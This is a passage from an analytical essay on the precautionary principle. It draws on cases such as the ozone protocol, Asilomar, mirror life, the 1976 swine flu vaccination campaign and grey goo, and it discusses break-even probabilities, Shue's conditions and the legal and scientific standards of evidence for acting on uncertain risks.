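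In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), they committed to cutting certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. Scientists had observed the ozone hole but were still gathering the aircraft measurements that firmly tied it to chlorine, so the negotiators acted before the cause was settled. Later amendments turned the cut into a phaseout, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The phaseout required much more of industry than the aerosol ban had, though more efficient equipment offset some of the cost. According to *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, this equipment was saving its owners $480 million a year by 2000.

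The aerosol ban supports the claim, often made by advocates of precaution, that the world acted on theory to protect the ozone layer. The expensive measures, however, came after the ozone hole was discovered.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. Their usual host, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people and expose them to the virus's genes. Nobody had seen an illness caused this way or measured how likely any of the steps was.

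In April 1974 a committee led by Berg recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and an international meeting (*Asilomar Conference*). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the halt the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that all researchers observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

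People now often describe Asilomar as a model of scientific self-government. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the conference "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants did not start serious work on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

The NIH guidelines issued in June 1976 matched containment to the guessed hazard of each experiment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH researchers then tested the risk by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less able to cause infection than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax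 its rules at the end of 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

The pause delayed certain experiments by about seven months. The guidelines were a greater burden, because they required special laboratories and delayed some work on tumour viruses for years. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter that announced the pause but later regretted it.

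Watson was right that the fears were exaggerated, but the pause looks like a good decision. It was short, it applied only to some experiments, and researchers could test the doubtful steps safely, because a bad result would have meant sick mice in a sealed room. The lack of accidents in the first years doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary, since the rules may have prevented some, and the decades of work under looser rules are much better evidence of that.

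### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, meaning that they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like gloves. All known organisms build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse them all at once.

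Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and, as some of them write in Think Global Health, people who had spent years working towards the technology. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check, and they would often fail to recognise reversed molecules. A mirror bacterium would find less food, but enough nutrients are identical to their mirror images that a hardy strain could grow in many environments. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

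The direct evidence covers only parts of this chain. Experiments show, for example, that immune cells have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments they use to trigger an immune response, and that such proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Nobody has observed how a whole mirror organism would behave.

The warning about mirror bacteria is more credible than a typical alarming story because of how it arose. Ornes recounts that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in 2019 and enthusiastically recommended funding for work on the bacteria. No immunologist attended. The microbiologist David Relman heard the case for danger in 2022 and consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping that one of them would find a flaw. A larger group then tried to refute the hypothesis and failed. Several of its members had wanted to build the organism, so they had reason to look hard for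 a mistake. However, a single funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid for some of the early research on the danger and later helped to fund the organisation that studies it. The experts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

Critics dispute different links:

- **Immunity:** The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Other critics point out that certain sugars already occur in both forms, and that the immune system recognises both.
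- **Treatment:** Perrin adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others.
- **Feasibility:** Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and a broad moratorium on early research premature.
- **Priority:** The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on a list of threats to humanity.

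The objection about antibiotics is the weakest, because antibiotics could treat patients but not the world's forests. Adamala and colleagues make the same point about all countermeasures. The objection about immunity is more serious, since most of the harm depends on that step. Researchers can investigate it with mirror molecules alone, but they can't test the whole chain of steps without creating a mirror bacterium. Physicists could use cosmic rays as a natural experiment to assess colliders, but there is no equivalent here because mirror bacteria have never existed in nature. The Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes many of the risks as scientific extrapolations, "not settled science", but still calls for global rules.

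Institutions have moved quickly on mirror life, a danger that Adamala and colleagues place at least a decade away. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have announced that they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. The White House approved a new policy on 20 July, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes creating mirror organisms, but it does not ban private work, according to the research-training organisation CITI Program. In October the European Commission's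 advisers favoured prevention over countermeasures in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*. No binding international prohibition exists. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention requires cooperation with China, because a mirror organism would be dangerous whoever made it.

A ban on creating mirror organisms would give up very little. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two US grants for mirror cells, both from 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together. The useful products are mirror molecules, such as drugs that last longer in the body, and chemists can make those without a living cell. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on research into these molecules. Even someone who thinks the danger improbable can therefore reasonably support the ban.

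Forbidding more research means giving up more of its benefits. Kate Adamala would stop before the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes could make medicines more efficiently and are still far from a living thing. Stopping where Adamala proposes would mean giving up something of value to block an intermediate step, so the case for it depends much more on how likely the later steps are.

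### The swine flu campaign of 1976

False alarms can come from the record of past events as well as from mechanistic arguments. In early 1976 influenza broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier died, about a dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that some 230 had caught the virus. It resembled the strain that scientists thought had caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had antibodies to it. Some virologists also believed that pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, but they based this pattern on even fewer events than the pattern of earthquakes at Parkfield.

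In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. By then no outbreak had appeared anywhere else, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, and the pandemic never came. About 45 million people received the vaccine before officials halted the campaign in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Investigators later identified 532 cases among vaccinated people, 32 of them fatal. Some of these people would have developed the syndrome anyway. The estimated extra risk was just under 1 in 100,000, which implies at most about 450 additional cases.

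*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review of the episode for the government, reports that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Even the lower figure justified making a vaccine. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, and the same share of the 1976 population would have been 1.4 million people. A 2% chance of that many deaths gives an expected toll of 28,000. This probably overstates the danger, because a new pandemic need not be as severe as 1918 and by 1976 doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza, but only a very large correction would change the conclusion.

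The decision to start vaccinating people in October was harder to defend. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. That would have risked some deaths during the weeks needed to distribute it, but the months without one since February had made a pandemic much less likely. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for treating manufacture and use as one decision, and for not deciding in advance what evidence would make them stop.

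The record was also misleading. Officials compared the new virus with the 1918 strain, the most memorable member of the reference class. It would have been better to compare it with all new influenza viruses that had spread among a few hundred people, but most such outbreaks probably died out unnoticed, so nobody could count them.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine made one copy every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would become 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped and could live on ordinary matter, they might consume the biosphere, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a wide audience in a magazine essay in 2000.

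The doubling arithmetic was correct, but it assumed that the self-replicating machines would never run short of energy or materials. No such machine existed, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build one because the "fingers" it would need to position single atoms would be too thick and too sticky. Drexler replied that the design did not need such fingers, and that living cells already assemble complicated molecules. But cells also give a reason to doubt the grey goo scenario, since bacteria have replicated for billions of years under strong selection to spread and have not consumed the planet.

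The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future and directed regulators instead to the possible toxicity of tiny manufactured particles. The same year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler revised the original warning in *Safe exponential manufacturing*. They argued that useful nanotechnology would work like a factory, with machines that are fixed in place and depend on supplied materials and instructions. A replicator that could survive in the wild would be much harder to design and would serve no industrial purpose, so nobody would make one by accident. They did not rule out someone eventually building one on purpose.

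The argument therefore failed because it assumed that engineers would need free-living replicators to do useful work. No government banned the technology, so the alarm did little harm beyond causing public anxiety and drawing some attention that other risks might have received. Not banning it was reasonable, because a ban would have stopped valuable research to prevent an accident that required several inventions nobody was close to making.

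The argument about mirror life has a similar structure, since it involves a replicator that escapes and meets little resistance, but its first steps are much better supported. Ordinary bacteria already feed, grow and divide, and the mirror image of a working chemical system should work just as well when it has suitable nutrients. Drexler's machines had no such working counterpart.

### Why remembered cases give no success rate

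The warnings people remember are a selected sample, so the share of them that proved right is an unreliable estimate of the base rate for mechanistic warnings in general. Suppose that experts issue 200 warnings, of which 20 are right. Historians record all 20, because disasters or famous treaties followed, but only 20 of the 180 false ones become well known. Half of the remembered warnings are then right, although the true share is 10%. A writer who collects only embarrassing false alarms from the same 200 can make warnings look less reliable than they are.

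It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a precaution was needed. If it works, the harm doesn't happen, so the precaution can look like an overreaction. The harm from a mistaken ban is also hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients whom an abandoned drug would have cured.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge each case. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told how it ended thought that outcome more probable than those who were not told, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know. Likewise, people who have heard of the ozone hole will find the evidence of 1974 more compelling than it was, and people who know that no pandemic came in 1976 will think the officials more foolish than they were.

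The examples show that a mechanistic argument can identify a real danger before anyone observes harm, even when it misses the most important process. They also show that researchers can start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence comes in. But the precautions that rested on mechanism alone imposed little burden: using different propellants, pausing for a few months, and refusing to fund organisms that hardly anyone needs. A sceptic who objects only to burdensome precautions can accept all of these.

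Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner made the most systematic search for false alarms in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged that only four were, including the swine flu campaign. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. This is good evidence that critics apply the label too freely. It does not show that 95% of precautions are justified, because the 88 cases came from critics' complaints and nobody has compiled a list of all the warnings ever issued.

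## Conditions under which precaution is reasonable

Since nobody knows what share of past warnings proved right, people have to judge each new warning by its own features. The simplest test is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent on average.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution that costs C and removes a share r of the risk prevents an average loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when this is more than C, which means when

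p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. For example, a coastal city might stand to lose $10,000 million if a storm surge came over its sea wall. Raising the lowest stretch would cost $1 million and remove a fifth of the risk. The break-even probability is 1 / (0.2 × 10,000), or 0.05%, so the city should do the work if the chance of such a surge during the wall's life is above 1 in 2,000. If the same improvement cost $100 million, the break-even probability would be 5%.

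Uncertainty about a probability affects the decision only when the plausible range includes the break-even point. Suppose experts can agree only that the chance of a surge is between 0.1% and 3%. If the work costs $1 million, it is worth doing even at 0.1%, and if it costs $100 million, it is not worth doing even at 3%, so a better estimate would not change the decision in either case. If the range were 1% to 20%, the decision about the $100 million version would depend on the true probability.

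In that case the city might pay for research first. If 1% and 20% are equally likely, building now prevents an average loss of $210 million, for a net gain of $110 million. A study that revealed the true probability would let the city build only if that probability was 20%, for a net gain of $300 million half the time, or $150 million on average. The study is therefore worth up to $40 million, provided the surge doesn't come while the city waits for the results.

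This weakens the sceptic's premise that an expensive precaution requires a credible estimate of the probability. The decision requires only a good reason to think that the probability is above the break-even point, which can be much easier to find than an estimate. But if the plausible range starts close to zero, it will include values on both sides of the break-even point for almost any expensive precaution, and the sceptic is right to ask for better evidence.

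The formula also depends on r, which people tend to examine less closely than p, even though a claim that a precaution will work can be as speculative as the claim that there is a danger. If the $100 million project removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 50%.

### Shue's three conditions

Some dangers are so poorly measured that experts can't even agree on a range. One response is the *maximin* rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome and ignores probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule's weakness with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and an option worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option even if the second is almost certain to yield 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where probabilities are missing or very insecure, people care little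 about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires that the outcomes be "realistic", but deciding which outcomes are realistic takes some evidence about how likely they are.

The philosopher Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, is more specific about what that evidence should be. Shue argues that people must act promptly and robustly when three conditions hold together:

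- *Massive loss*: the possible losses are enormous.
- *Threshold likelihood*: scientists understand well the mechanism that would cause the losses, and the conditions it needs are accumulating.
- *Non-excessive cost*: preventing the losses does not cost too much.

Threshold likelihood takes the place of a probability. Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement", because without it people would have to respond to every disaster they could imagine. *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* mentions the possibility that all the oxygen on Earth might burst into flame, which would be a massive loss but has no known mechanism.

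Shue also argues against treating an unknown probability as a small one. People seem to assume that a probability they can't make out must be tiny, but a driver who can't see through fog has learned nothing about the size of what is ahead. An unknown probability isn't necessarily large either, so Shue asks for separate evidence that a mechanism for the harm exists and that the conditions for it are accumulating. When that evidence exists, Shue wants people to keep reducing the danger until further reductions would cost an inordinate amount or they find compelling evidence that the probability is low.

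The main reason not to wait is that the last chance to prevent a disaster may pass long before the disaster happens. Shue's example is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Glaciologists reported in 2014 that part of it had begun to collapse, a process likely to take two or three centuries. They also reported that one of its ice streams was already out of balance before 1996. If they are right, the chance to prevent the collapse passed before most people knew about it. Shue treats the collapse as certain, but the title of one paper he cites describes it only as "potentially under way".

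The ice sheet is also an awkward example for Shue's test, because waiting until the conditions for a catastrophe are visibly accumulating can mean acting too late. In the earlier essay, Shue set catastrophes of this kind aside to avoid alarmism, partly because the conditions for them did not yet seem to be accumulating.

A different weakness is that the third condition reintroduces probability. Shue judges whether a cost is excessive by the size of the possible loss and by what else the money could do. For example, he would not divert money needed to save people from starvation. But food aid is very likely to save lives, so comparing it with a precaution requires some idea of how likely the precaution is to matter. A city that pays $100 million to cut a possible $10,000 million loss by a fifth is implicitly treating that loss as at least 5% likely. Threshold likelihood is therefore most useful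 for cheap measures, where knowing that the probability isn't negligible may be enough.

"Well understood" is also a matter of degree. The CFC warning of 1974 came fairly close to Shue's standard, since chemists had measured the main reactions and the gases were building up in the air. The grey goo warning fell far short of it, and many cases fall between these two. Shue offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a danger that fails them may still deserve a response. An asteroid with a calculated 3% chance of hitting a city would deserve one even though the conditions for an impact were not accumulating.

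### How precautionary principles differ

Shue's test is one version of the *precautionary principle*, a name for many rules for guarding against harms that science has not yet established. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) uses the philosopher Neil Manson's scheme, which divides every version into three parts. The damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition describes how much people must know about its cause, and the remedy is what they should then do.

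The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which the United Nations adopted in 1992. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *Precautionary Principle* covers only severe global harm but is stricter, forbidding a suspect activity unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. Manson constructed a "catastrophe principle" to show what goes wrong when the knowledge condition is too weak.

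| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat whose causes are not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| NECSI | Severe global harm | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Don't go ahead |
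| Manson's catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Take precautions |
| Shue | Massive loss | A well-understood mechanism and accumulating conditions | Act robustly, at non-excessive cost |

The Rio version requires very little. As Turner and Hartzell point out, a company that takes no precautions still complies if it gives an excuse other than scientific uncertainty. The Wingspread version requires more but doesn't specify who must act, how much they must spend, or what to do when a measure protects health but harms the environment.

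Turner and Hartzell find that the knowledge condition is especially hard to set. Almost any activity triggers the principle if the condition is too weak, and if it is too strong, the principle no longer covers the uncertain dangers it was meant to address. They doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible. That seems too pessimistic if people only want to know which dangers deserve a serious look, because a rough standard is enough for that. Their criticism is fair when applied to anyone who expects the principle to settle how much to spend.

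They also distinguish four kinds of remedy: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and preparing to repair the damage. A repair fund may be the best choice for a pesticide spill, but it is useless if the harm leaves nobody to carry out the repairs.

Lauren Hartzell, now Hartzell-Nichols, later developed a principle for catastrophes alone. In *A Climate of Risk*, she calls it the Catastrophic Precautionary Principle and applies it to climate change. Its eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, what people must know before they act, and which measures are appropriate. She adopted threshold likelihood from Shue but disagrees with him about cost. She thinks it is a mistake to build cost into the principle and would consider it only when deciding how to carry the principle out. Shue replies that her principle states a duty that other considerations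 can outweigh. He is trying to say when action is required all things considered, so he can't leave cost for later.

The two views will often lead to the same decision, but they differ on what it means when people can't afford a precaution. For Hartzell-Nichols, those people are still failing to meet a duty, which gives them a reason to keep looking for a cheaper way. For Shue, his conditions are not met. Hartzell-Nichols's view is better at keeping attention on the danger, while Shue's is more useful to a government that has to decide this year.

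### Precautions that create risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, including the precaution. Suppose a new vaccine could stop a pandemic but has a suspected risk of severe side effects in billions of people. NECSI's rule seems to forbid releasing it without near-certainty that it is safe. But withholding it also carries a suspected risk of severe global harm, so the rule seems to forbid that too. *Precautions & nature* contrasts strong versions with weak ones like Rio's, which it describes as versions no reasonable person could object to.

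The break-even formula can include such risks. If the precaution itself has a probability s of causing the loss L, it is worth its cost when

p > (C/L + s) / r

In the city's case, a side risk of 1 in 10,000 would double the break-even probability for the $1 million project, from 0.05% to 0.1%. So a measure that costs little money can still need strong evidence.

It can even be unclear which option is the cautious one. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding an iron compound might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Scientists hold three opinions:

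| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 and not −17. Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, minimises the largest amount by which people could fall short of the best choice. It recommends adding the iron, because the largest shortfall is then 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. The break-even test is more useful than either rule because it shows the scientists what to investigate. Adding iron lowers the outcome by 5 but prevents a loss of 12 if the first opinion is right, so they need to find out whether that opinion has more than a 5 in 12 chance (about 42%) of being right.

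Defenders have also revised the principle itself. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a version of the principle never recommend against its own precautions, and that people choose the cheapest measure that meets this condition. In the vaccine case, that would mean adjusting how much evidence of danger the principle requires until it no longer forbids both options.

Hartzell-Nichols (2012) argues in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet cannot be an appropriate precaution against climate change if it threatens a catastrophe of its own. This rule is a sensible default because people know little about the side effects of untried interventions. Taken strictly, though, it would reject a measure with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, even if that measure eliminated a 1 in 10 chance of an equally bad one.

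Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against the worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. He therefore disagrees with defenders of precaution like Shue less than it first appears.

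### Conflicts with consistent choice

A more technical objection is that precautionary rules conflict with basic requirements of consistent choice. Martin Peterson published a proof of such a conflict in 2006, and Stefánsson strengthened it in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018).

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs. Almost nobody thinks that the slightest increase in the chance of a catastrophe outweighs every ordinary benefit. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which most people support for its benefits even if they have heard that it may be catastrophic. A precautionary rule that allows trade-offs must be able to disregard small risks, and Stefánsson considers two ways of doing so.

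A precautionary rule can disregard small *differences* in risk. Suppose a rule prefers the safer of two policies whenever their chances of catastrophe differ by more than one percentage point. Policy A has a 2% chance. Policy B has a 2.1% chance and a benefit that makes it at least as good as A. Policy C has a 2.2% chance and a further benefit that makes it at least as good as B. After eleven such steps, the chance is 3.1%. The rule ranks this last policy below A because its chance of catastrophe is 1.1 points higher, even though each policy is at least as good as the one before it. This violates *transitivity*, the requirement that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

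The other way is to disregard any risk below a fixed *level*, such as 1%. This avoids the problem with transitivity, but a regulator can no longer judge policies one at a time. Six products that each add 0.2% to the chance of catastrophe would all pass individually, although together they add 1.2%. Stefánsson points out that a planner would have to evaluate every policy that will ever come up at once, which nobody can do.

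Steel answered Peterson's version by arguing that people with only rough information can't say what benefit would exactly offset an increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson's version avoids this reply because it assumes only that some benefit would at least offset the increase. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that Peterson's rule takes account of only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. He also argues that catastrophes may be so bad that no ordinary benefit can compensate for them. Stefánsson concedes that his proof does not work against people who reject all trade-offs, but finds their view too implausible to discuss. If death counts as a catastrophe, their view would forbid crossing the road to buy bread.

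Steel accepts the result and uses it to identify which of the usual requirements he has to give up. Someone who wants to keep them all has good reason not to base the final decision on a cutoff. A cutoff can still help decide which dangers to analyse, and the break-even test can then compare the options. The test can't violate transitivity because it ranks options by a single number, but it needs at least a rough probability.

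### Far-fetched dangers and untested estimates

As the loss L grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero, so under the break-even test someone can apparently justify any precaution by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In a dialogue by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep this promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

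Manson's reply, as Turner and Hartzell report it, is that if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, a bare possibility that the precaution will cause a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. This resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God to avoid possible eternal punishment, but for all anyone knows, a god might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Far-fetched possibilities on each side cancel out, much as they did for the dropped pencil. They stop cancelling out when there is evidence for only one side, such as a tested mechanism.

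Pascal's mugging is a problem only when the probability is tiny. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion is the sort of risk insurers handle every day, and its expected loss does not depend on an astronomical number. A sceptic who calls a warning a Pascal's mugging has to show that the probability is tiny, and cannot do so by pointing to the size of the possible loss.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a related objection in 2011. He argued that people shouldn't take an estimate of expected value at face value when it comes from a rough, untested calculation. They should combine it with a prior, meaning what they would have expected without the calculation, and give the estimate less weight the more error it is likely to contain. If both are bell-shaped, the combined estimate is

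(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

where m is the average of the prior and s its spread, while e is the new estimate and t the spread of its likely error. Suppose safety measures usually save about 1 life per million dollars, with a spread of 1, and a new argument implies that some measure would save 100. If the likely error is also 100, the combined estimate is only 1.01 lives. If tests reduce the likely error to 10, it rises to 2. If they reduce it to 1, it rises to about 50. The same argument can therefore deserve almost no weight or a great deal, depending on how well people have tested it.

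This is a strong argument for testing, but the size of the correction depends on the prior. Under a bell-shaped prior, a measure a hundred times better than usual is practically impossible. If a few measures save most of the lives, as a few epidemics cause most of the deaths, the right prior has a heavy tail and the correction is much smaller. People who disagree about a warning may also disagree about which past measures to base the prior on, which is the problem of reference classes again. The correction applies to both sides of a debate, so untested claims that an activity is safe, or that a ban would work, also need adjusting towards what is usual.

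### How a court and a cancer agency decide

Institutions have had to set a standard of evidence while philosophers still disagree about it. In December 1998 the European Union withdrew permission to use four antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers had used them to speed the growth of healthy animals. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made another of the four, challenged the withdrawal in court.

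The case for the ban was mechanistic. Bacteria in the animals could become resistant to virginiamycin and related drugs, the resistance could pass to bacteria in people, and doctors could then lose medicines they needed (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). After Denmark asked for action, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health there, and that a full assessment had to wait for figures on how much resistance was passing to people. Danish doctors were not yet using the related drugs on patients. But Danish authorities then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could transfer.

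In *Pfizer* (case T-13/99), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. It ruled that authorities do not have to prove that a risk is real or how serious it would be, but they cannot base a measure on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on "mere conjecture". They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are excellent, independent and open about their work. They may depart from the experts' advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The court found enough support for the chain in three studies. It also gave weight to the fact that resistance is almost impossible to reverse, and noted that waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution.

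The court held that a partly tested chain of causes can legally justify a costly measure, but it didn't specify how probable the harm has to be. It left politicians to decide what level of risk society should accept, and Segnana agrees that scientists have no special authority over that choice. The case was also easier than some others because each link involved familiar biology, researchers could study the transfer of resistance without causing an epidemic, and the EU described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

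The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has more detailed rules for classifying substances and other agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Its revised preamble (IARC, 2019) sets out how it combines studies of people, experiments on animals and mechanistic evidence, such as signs that an agent damages DNA. IARC says that strong mechanistic evidence has played a growing part in its classifications since 1991.

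Mechanistic evidence can make up for insufficient evidence from studies of people. IARC normally puts an agent in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", when such studies are sufficient by themselves. It can also do so when they are not, if the agent causes cancer in animals and there is strong evidence from exposed people that the mechanism operates in them. In 2023 it placed PFOA, an industrial chemical once common in non-stick coatings, in Group 1 on this basis.

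Evidence about mechanism can also reduce concern. IARC found sufficient evidence that SV40, the monkey virus Paul Berg had planned to put into bacteria, causes cancer in animals. But it placed the virus in Group 3, "not classifiable", because there was no persuasive evidence that the process seen in rodents operates in people. IARC (2019) lists SV40 among the agents whose classification depended on mechanism.

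IARC's approach works well partly because scientists have studied many confirmed carcinogens and know which characteristics they tend to share. A new chemical with several of those characteristics belongs to a known reference class, so past cases support the mechanistic evidence. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such class of confirmed cases. IARC also assesses only whether an agent *can* cause cancer, not how many people will get cancer at ordinary doses or how much to spend on preventing it.

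### Whether a causal claim needs both kinds of evidence

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the effect is more common when the cause is present and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. This is now known as the *Russo–Williamson thesis*.

Correlations and mechanisms each make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may have a hidden explanation, and a plausible mechanism can make a causal link more credible. But another mechanism that nobody has noticed may outweigh the known one. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of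 743 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but they also caused other, fatal rhythm disturbances.

Some philosophers reject the thesis because doctors seem to have established certain causes, such as smoking for lung cancer, before they knew the mechanism in any detail. Defenders reply that a plausible outline of a mechanism was enough. On either view, the thesis is a problem for warnings about unprecedented events, because nobody can compare how often the catastrophe happens with and without its supposed cause.

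A precaution can be worth taking at a probability of 5% or less, even though Russo and Williamson require more than that to establish a cause. Their thesis is more helpful when people apply it to each link of a causal chain separately. For example, researchers could show both that feeding antibiotics to animals is followed by more resistant bacteria and how the bacteria become resistant. Links with both kinds of support deserve much more trust than links with only a plausible story. But as the heart drugs showed, testing one link gives little evidence about whether the whole chain produces the expected result.

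### Features to test

Some features of a warning affect how probable the harm is, and others affect the break-even probability or the value of waiting. People can investigate all of the following before they have a reliable estimate of the risk:

- **Tested links.** Which steps have experiments or observations behind them, and how much of the conclusion depends on the steps that don't?
- **Accumulating conditions.** Is whatever the mechanism requires becoming more common, and can anyone measure it? Chemists could measure CFCs in the air, but nobody could point to a growing stock of parts for grey goo.
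- **Precursors.** Has part of the chain already happened outside an experiment, and how close did it come to the full harm? An absence of precursors counts against a mechanism only if the mechanism implies that there should have been some by now.
- **Size and reversibility of the loss.** How much could people lose, and could they repair the damage or learn from a first case? A large loss lowers the break-even probability. An irreversible one also removes the chance to correct a mistake.
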